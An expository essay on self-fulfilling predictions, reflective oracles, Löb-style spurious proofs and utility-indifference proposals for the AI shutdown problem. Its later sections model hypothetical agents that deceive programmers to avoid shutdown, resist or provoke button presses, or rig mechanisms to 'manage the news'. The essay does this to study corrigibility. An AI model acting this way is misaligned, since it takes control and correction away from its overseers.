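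For example, suppose wheat sells for 120 minus half the price that farmers expect, because farmers who expect a high price plant more. Without a forecast, they expect 100, and the price turns out to be 70. An economist who predicts this and announces 70 will be wrong, because farmers who believe the announcement plant less and the price rises to 85. The correct announcement is 80. If farmers move only halfway from their original expectation towards the announced price, the correct announcement is 76.

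The forecaster therefore has to know how far people will believe the forecast as well as how they will act on it. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters may never have this information, even if a correct forecast exists. Trial and error can fail too. Suppose each result becomes the next announcement. With the agent whose effort falls gradually, announcing 51 produces 47, and the following results are 59, 23, 80 and 20, after which they alternate between 80 and 20. Omega avoids this only because it can work out the solution in advance.

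Continuity is also a demanding assumption. Votes come in whole numbers, for instance, so an election result cannot vary smoothly with a poll. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied public predictions in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

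Discounting provides a stronger guarantee. A function is a contraction if it always brings two numbers closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c × |x − y|

for some c below 1. The function 1 + 0.9V is a contraction with c = 0.9. A contraction cannot have two fixed points, because it would leave the distance between them unchanged instead of shrinking it. It always has one, which we can find by applying the function repeatedly. Starting from 0, the function 1 + 0.9V gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 10, and the fiftieth gives 9.95.

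The factor of 0.9 can represent a preference for earlier rewards or a risk that the game will end. If the coin game has a 10% chance of ending after each toss, its equation becomes V = max(0, 0.9V), and 0 is the only solution. Omega's unlimited series of exact promises has no such factor.

### When the payoff depends on what the agent expected

People form expectations about their own choices without any announcement, and these expectations can change what the choices are worth. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) describe a person who cares both about what she gets and about how it compares with what she expected, with losses counting for more than gains of the same size. A plan is a personal equilibrium if carrying it out is the best she can do once she expects to carry it out.

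The main example is a woman shopping for shoes. Suppose the shoes are worth $100 to her and she knows they cost $120. On top of the ordinary value of the purchase, she counts each gain once and each loss three times.

| What she expected | Utility of buying | Utility of not buying |
|---|---|---|
| To buy | −20 | −180 |
| Not to buy | −280 | 0 |

If she expected to buy, leaving without the shoes saves her $120 but feels like losing them, so it is worth 120 − 300 = −180. If she expected not to buy, the purchase has an ordinary value of −20, a gain of 100 and a loss of 360, for a total of −280. She therefore does whatever she expected to do, and both plans are personal equilibria. With these weights, the same is true at any price from $50 to $200.

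At $120 there is a third equilibrium, in which she expects to buy with probability 7/11. That expectation makes her indifferent between buying and not buying, so she may buy with that probability. But this equilibrium is unstable, because if she expected to buy with even a slightly higher probability, she would prefer to buy.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people can adopt any plan they will carry out, and so choose the equilibrium with the highest expected utility. At $120 the shopper plans to go without the shoes, because that plan is worth 0 and planning to buy is worth −20. If she knows the price in advance, this rule has her buy the shoes when they cost less than they are worth to her and leave them when they cost more.

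A unique solution can still be bad for the agent. Suppose the shoes are equally likely to be free or to cost $50. Kőszegi and Rabin show that buying at either price is the only personal equilibrium. The shopper can't sincerely plan to go without, because she would take free shoes. Once she expects that she may get them, she would rather pay $50 than leave without them. If she weighs losses nine times as heavily as gains, the purchase has an average ordinary value of 75, but comparing what she pays with what she might have paid lowers her utility by 100 on average. Her average total is −25, so she would be better off if the shop were closed.

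### Payoffs written as programs

Computer programs can also define a payoff that depends on the agent's own choice. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, one program is an agent that takes either a $5 note or a $10 note, and another is the universe, which runs the agent and pays out the amount it took. The agent reasons about the universe, so its program has to include the universe's program, which in turn includes the agent's.

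A program can obtain its own complete text without being infinitely long by using a technique called quining. The program contains a template with a gap and an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the template. Following the instruction produces the program's complete text, which the program can then examine like any other data. Stephen Kleene proved that programs can always obtain their own descriptions in this way.

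A well-formed definition may still fail to produce a payoff. For example, a program that calculates its output by running itself and doubling the result never finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a similar problem for two players who each try to predict the other by running the other's program. Each simulation contains another simulation, so neither player ever acts. An agent that instead searches for proofs up to a fixed length always finishes its search.

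### An agent misled by its own proofs

Proof search has a different weakness, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants as much money as possible chooses between $5 and $10. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, though it is hard to see how such a proof could exist.

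The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can prove statements about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
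2. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove step 4.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P, and the agent takes the $5.

Every step is valid and P is true. The agent's error is to treat "if I take $10, I get nothing" as information about the $10 note, when the statement is true only because the agent leaves the note alone. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The belief leads to the choice that makes it true, so learning or thinking more doesn't correct it. Gaifman's acyclicity principle would exclude the proof as a reason, because the proof depends on the choice the agent is still making.

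Several obvious remedies only partly work. An agent that tries short proofs first will take the $10 here, because the genuine proofs are short. But if the universe's program is harder to predict, a spurious proof may be shorter than a genuine one. Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own action doesn't guarantee sensible expectations either. An agent that always turns left may believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It may then expect a damaged agent to suffer other disasters, and so keep turning left.

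We could also force the agent to try each option occasionally, at moments it can't foresee. It then learns from experience, but only about acts nobody could have predicted. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read its program. The interviewer might overlook a rare, random theft, but would never hire an applicant whose policy is to steal.

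Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a procedure that avoids this trap by considering outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a policy that provably leads there, and it adopts the first one it finds. If it could prove that it will not adopt a certain policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a false assumption. It would then adopt the policy, unless it had already found another route to the best outcome. So if the proof system is consistent, the procedure can't reject a good policy because of a misleading proof, as the five-and-ten agent does.

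The procedure is less reliable when it evaluates other agents. Suppose a program always chooses "low", even though "medium" has a higher payoff and "high" has the highest. Because the procedure can prove that the program never chooses "medium", it may conclude that "medium" is the program's best option. The procedure also has to decide whether a proof of any length exists, which no ordinary program can do.

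Löb's theorem can also lead to a good outcome. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, because each copy's cooperation appears to depend on the other's.

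The agents cooperate. The system can prove that if a short enough proof of their cooperation exists, they will find it and cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that such a proof exists, provided the limit is high enough. Critch and colleagues established this in 2022, and Duclaux and colleagues have formalized the theory in the proof checker Lean.

Another response is to change the logic. If an agent accepts, for every statement, that the statement is true if it is provable, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove every statement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in a similar way once agents can make statements about their own reasoning. It proposes two new logics that avoid the problem.

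### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues guarantee that a solution exists by allowing some answers to be random. They imagine an oracle that programs can consult, which answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The program being asked about may consult the same oracle. A reflective oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

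Their test case is a program designed to make the oracle wrong. It queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a is below ½, the oracle must always answer yes, which requires a = 1. If a is above ½, it must always answer no, which requires a = 0. Only a = ½ is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also shows.

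The agent that works only when it expects to do badly can use the same device. It asks the oracle whether its position is worth more than 50, then rests if so and works if not. (We can pose this question using a program that outputs 1 with probability equal to the position's value divided by 100.) If the agent rests with probability a, its position is worth 80 − 60a, and the only consistent solution is again a = ½, which gives a value of 50.

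Here the oracle's answer is random, not the agent's response to it. Before the oracle answers, "at least 50" and "at most 50" are both true. But an agent that hears "yes" will rest, and its position is then worth 20. Omega could honestly imitate the oracle only if it based its promise on the probabilities from before the announcement.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that handles all such questions at once. They also show that when several agents use it to compare their actions, the agents play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If both players chose by fixed programs and predicted each other perfectly, whoever was about to lose would switch. With a reflective oracle, each player shows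 heads half the time.

No ordinary program can compute the oracle's answers exactly. But some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that approach the correct answers, with no way to tell how close any guess is. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use such oracles to solve an old problem about players who learn to predict each other (*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, 2025). They construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who are unsure which members of the set their opponents are using. When such players repeat a known game indefinitely, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

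Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. A player in the card game needs such beliefs to know what a star is worth. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a similar result for pure forecasting. It studies an ideal predictor that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. With a reflective oracle, this predictor can learn processes computed from its own forecasts. Its total penalty for errors exceeds that of any one such process by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence becomes.

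### Which solution holds

Proving that a solution exists doesn't determine which one will come about if there are several. Suppose good news encourages an agent, so it works if Omega announces 50 or more and rests otherwise. An announcement of 80 would then be true, and so would an announcement of 20. Omega's honesty and accuracy therefore don't determine which it announces, though the agent does four times as well after hearing 80. In Palacio-Vera's model, people who act as they expect others to act create the same ambiguity. A forecast of a bank run can be correct because it causes the run, even if a forecast of calm would also have been correct.

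Reflective oracles do not settle which fixed point is chosen either. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to play it. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. Sharing an oracle lets the players coordinate, but the theory does not explain why they have that oracle rather than another.

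Each of the other approaches needs its own reason for preferring one solution over another. Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper can choose the best equilibrium because she makes the plan herself. The two copies of DupocBot cooperate because the required proof exists, regardless of what anyone prefers. We could also favour stable solutions, which trial and error would eventually find, but this would rule out announcing 50 to the agent whose effort falls gradually.

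Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy may not lead it to a solution. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10% plus 0.8 times the announced chance, so the only correct announcement is 50%. Suppose also that the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, counted as 1 for a run and 0 otherwise. Announcing 50% then gives an average penalty of 0.25. Announcing 100% makes the true chance 90% and gives an average penalty of only 0.1, so the forecaster does better by announcing a false probability. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* concerns a remedy in which training adjusts the forecast as though it had no effect on the outcome. In this example, each adjustment would move the announcement towards the chance it had produced, and so towards 50%.

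Omega has no such incentive to mislead, but it still has to choose when several announcements would be true. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor can control an agent by choosing among the consistent predictions, while the agent determines which predictions are consistent by choosing how it would respond to each. If the agent resolves to work whatever it hears, 80 is the only true announcement. This is another argument for choosing by policy, though again the agent must be able to keep its resolution.

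Choosing responses in advance can also work against the better predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Any pair that adds up to exactly 10 is consistent, because neither player could gain by changing only their own number. The person knows the program can predict them perfectly, so they write 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, the most it can get.

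## Compensating an agent with the utility it would otherwise have had

Omega has to solve for a consistent level only because the agent's choices respond to the announcement. AI safety researchers designed a payment that cannot affect an artificial agent's choices, so that it would have no reason to protect or press its off switch.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy a machine if it turned against people. A capable machine would take control of the detonator before turning on them. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed creating this indifference by adjusting the machine's utilities, which the designers could do without understanding its goals.

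### The formula

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analysed the idea in a three-step model. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if they press the button and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Simply giving the agent one goal for normal operation and another for shutdown doesn't work. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the programmers are 50% likely to press the shutdown button. Leaving them alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If deceiving them lowers the value of normal operation to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent deceives them. If shutting down were worth 20 instead, the agent would want them to press the button and might do harm to make them.

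Soares and colleagues therefore add a payment, f, to the shutdown goal:

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if nobody presses,

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if somebody presses,

where

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

Here a1 is the agent's first action, o is what it then observes, including whether anybody pressed the button, and a2 is its second action. U_N is the utility function for the normal goal, U_S is the one for shutting down, and U is the combination the agent maximises. E[U_N | no press; a1] is the average of U_N if the agent does a1 and nobody presses the button, and the last term is the average of U_S if somebody presses it.

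In the example, the compensation is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent gets 4 + 6 = 10 if the programmers press, the same as if they don't. The compensation is only a term in the function that the agent maximises, so nobody hands anything over. Deception is now worth 9 whether or not the programmers press, and honesty is worth 10, so the agent chooses honesty. The zero point of U_S doesn't matter, because adding 100 to every value of U_S lowers the compensation by 100.

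### Settling the later choices first

The 10 and the 4 are both expectations over what the agent does afterwards. This seems circular, because the payment depends on the agent's second action, which the agent chooses by maximising a function that includes the payment.

Soares and colleagues avoid the circle by making the compensation depend only on the first action. The agent's later choices can't alter it, so it adds the same amount to every remaining option and doesn't change which is best. Suppose that after someone presses the button, the agent can shut down cleanly, which is worth 4, or keep running, which is worth 0. Compensation of 6 raises these values to 10 and 6, and a clean shutdown is still better by 4. If nobody presses the button, there is no compensation. The designers can therefore work out the second action in each case without knowing its size, then calculate the two averages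 and subtract one from the other to get the compensation.

Omega's gift to Professor Procrastinate lacked this protection. He would get it only if he accepted the review and didn't write it, so the gift could change whether he wrote it. Here, the agent is compensated for the press whatever it does next.

If the programmers have several chances to press, the function needs a separate compensation term for each one, which the designers can calculate by backward induction. If the agent ends up with 10 whether or not the programmers press tomorrow, then today's baseline is also 10, so the baseline doesn't grow as it did when Omega kept returning with new offers.

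### When earlier acts move the expectations

The agent's first action can change either average, and the payment then changes too. The table gives some examples.

| First action | Normal value | Shutdown value | Payment | Total, pressed or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Find a better way to work | 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Prepare for a smoother shutdown | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
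| Save effort by making shutdown disastrous | 10.1 | −1,000 | 1,010.1 | 10.1 |

A payment fixed permanently at 6 would fail in the second and third rows. After finding a better way to work, the agent would have 12 without a press and 10 with one, so it would resist a press. After preparing for a smoother shutdown, it would have 13 with a press and 10 without, so it would try to cause a press.

Recalculating the payment removes both incentives, but it also makes the agent ignore the shutdown column. Soares and colleagues prove that, before the button's state is known, the agent acts exactly like one that pursues only the normal goal and believes nobody will press the button. It therefore chooses the fourth row over the first for a gain of 0.1. In their example, an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery could make the machines stop when somebody presses the button, but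 it won't if doing so is even slightly inconvenient.

They think this objection is hard to meet because the compensation itself causes the problem. They want the agent to preserve its ability to shut down and otherwise pursue its normal goal, but they have no account of how much of that goal it should give up to preserve that ability. Defining the shutdown goal is also difficult, because an agent constructing a building might endanger people by stopping every machine at once.

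Their other main objection is that the agent can change which histories count as "no press". Suppose a fair coin is about to land, and the normal goal gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the average utility without a press is 10. The payment raises the agent's utility after tails to that average, so building the arm is worth 10, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads.

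An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to acting destructively after bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button. It would also want to remove any mechanism that presses the button after good luck. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which critics accuse of "managing the news", and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help.

### Choosing the alternative

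The arm works because the payment after tails depends on how well the agent would have done after heads. Armstrong's original proposal compares only histories that are identical until a random event the agent cannot influence, such as a quantum measurement. The designers make one result of that event trigger the shutdown.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, adapts this to an agent whose goal changes from u to v. The signal to change passes through a device that has a minute chance of blocking it permanently. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

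v − E(v | signal gets through) + E(u | signal blocked),

plus a constant left over from any earlier changes. A short note, *Indifference utility functions*, states explicitly that both expectations assume somebody has pressed the button. After tails, an agent with a blocked signal would have 0, so its compensation brings it only to 0. Building the arm is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as watching. The chance of blocking has to be above zero, because otherwise the average over histories with a blocked signal is undefined. The stopping value of a player who was certain to draw again raised the same difficulty.

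This baseline has its own drawback, because it includes every other effect of a press. Suppose the programmers would smash a machine that failed to respond, so the normal goal is worth only 2 if the signal is blocked. The agent then gets 2 if the button is pressed and 10 if it isn't, so it resists the press. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds a similar fault in compensating the agent with the value it expects once it has reached the point where the button matters, since the agent may still avoid reaching that point. The paper suggests using the value the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown, but that kind of baseline made the arm attractive.

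It is less clear whether Armstrong's version protects the ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues say it avoids the machinery problem, though they think it still leads the agent to take bad gambles, as if it held false beliefs. But Armstrong lists the problem as unresolved, and his proof supports him. It shows that if an act changes only the expected value of v, the compensation cancels the change, so the agent has no reason to protect its future goal. He accepts that an indifferent agent must be willing to sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

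Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, state the payment in terms of policies. It is the highest value any policy could achieve under the old goal, minus the value the agent's own policy is predicted to achieve under the new goal. This matches the earlier formula if the agent would have pursued the old goal perfectly. If the agent could have achieved 10 under the old goal but would have achieved only 8, the payment makes a press worth 10, so the agent has a reason to seek one.

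They illustrate the method with a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later receives a reward of 1 for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. Inspectors check one customer in a hundred and penalise the robot for mistakes. If the robot just adds up its rewards, giving everyone a wristband is worth 0.99 per customer, and giving them only to people who look old enough is worth about 0.50. The compensation cancels the expected reward from drinks, so the robot gives wristbands only to those who look old enough. Another of their methods rewards sales according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. That depends on the customer's age, which the robot cannot change.

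*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses one of the agent's own options as the baseline. The agent can reject any change to its goal without losing reward, and its reward for accepting is what it would have expected from rejecting, plus a small bonus. If rejecting is worth 10 and the bonus is 0.01, accepting is worth 10.01. The agent gains nothing by giving up reward to prevent the change, because it could have rejected the change without giving up any.

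### Preferences only between histories of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed an approach without compensation in 2025. His agent has preferences only between histories in which shutdown occurs at the same time. It may prefer one short history to another, but has no preference between a short history and a long one, however good either is. This violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern requirement that an agent can compare any two options.

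Suppose an agent that allows shutdown has a 90% chance of an early shutdown, with 2 units of work done, and a 10% chance of a late one, with 10 units done. Resisting reduces the work done by 1 unit in either case and swaps the probabilities. An agent that maximises expected work resists, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 is more than 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. To remove its reason to resist, the designers could compensate it with 8 units of utility for an early shutdown. Thornley's agent compares allowing with resisting separately for each shutdown time. Allowing gives 2 units rather than 1 if shutdown is early, and 10 rather than 9 if it is late, so the agent allows shutdown without compensation.

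The comparison is harder if one option is better for an early shutdown and another for a late one. Suppose an investment yields 1 if shutdown is early and 13 if it is late, while ordinary work yields 2 and 10. In Thornley's proposal, the designers choose a weight for each possible length of the agent's history, and the agent adds up the weighted values. With equal weights, investing scores 14 and ordinary work scores 12. If the longer length has a quarter of the weight of the shorter one, ordinary work scores higher, at 4.5 to 4.25. These weights compare gains at different lengths, but they don't make a short history as good as a long one. The proposal therefore doesn't need the utility a short-lived agent would have had by lasting longer.

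It still needs the value of each option given each length, and those values depend on the agent's later choices, so earlier acts can still manage the news. In the coin example, suppose that early shutdown has a 10% chance and is worth 0. A late shutdown is worth 10 after heads and 0 after tails, or 5 on average. If an arm raises the chance of early shutdown after tails to 90%, a late shutdown has a 90% chance of following heads, and its average value rises to 9. The agent would build the arm if doing so took few enough resources. Thornley accepts this, but expects such devices to take a lot of resources. The agent would also have to build the arm before the coin landed, because changing the chance of shutdown afterwards would not alter the value at either length.

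Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the agent reasons like someone who refuses to pay taxes because they will be richer for not having paid, whether or not they go to jail. That reasoning leaves out the effect of paying on the chance of jail. Thorstad discusses experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid while choosing at random between runs of different lengths. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length. But in one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five and brings a second coin within reach. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins.

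Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the expected number of coins. The loss is hard to avoid, because an agent that pressed the button to get the extra coins would have the same reason to delay its own shutdown.
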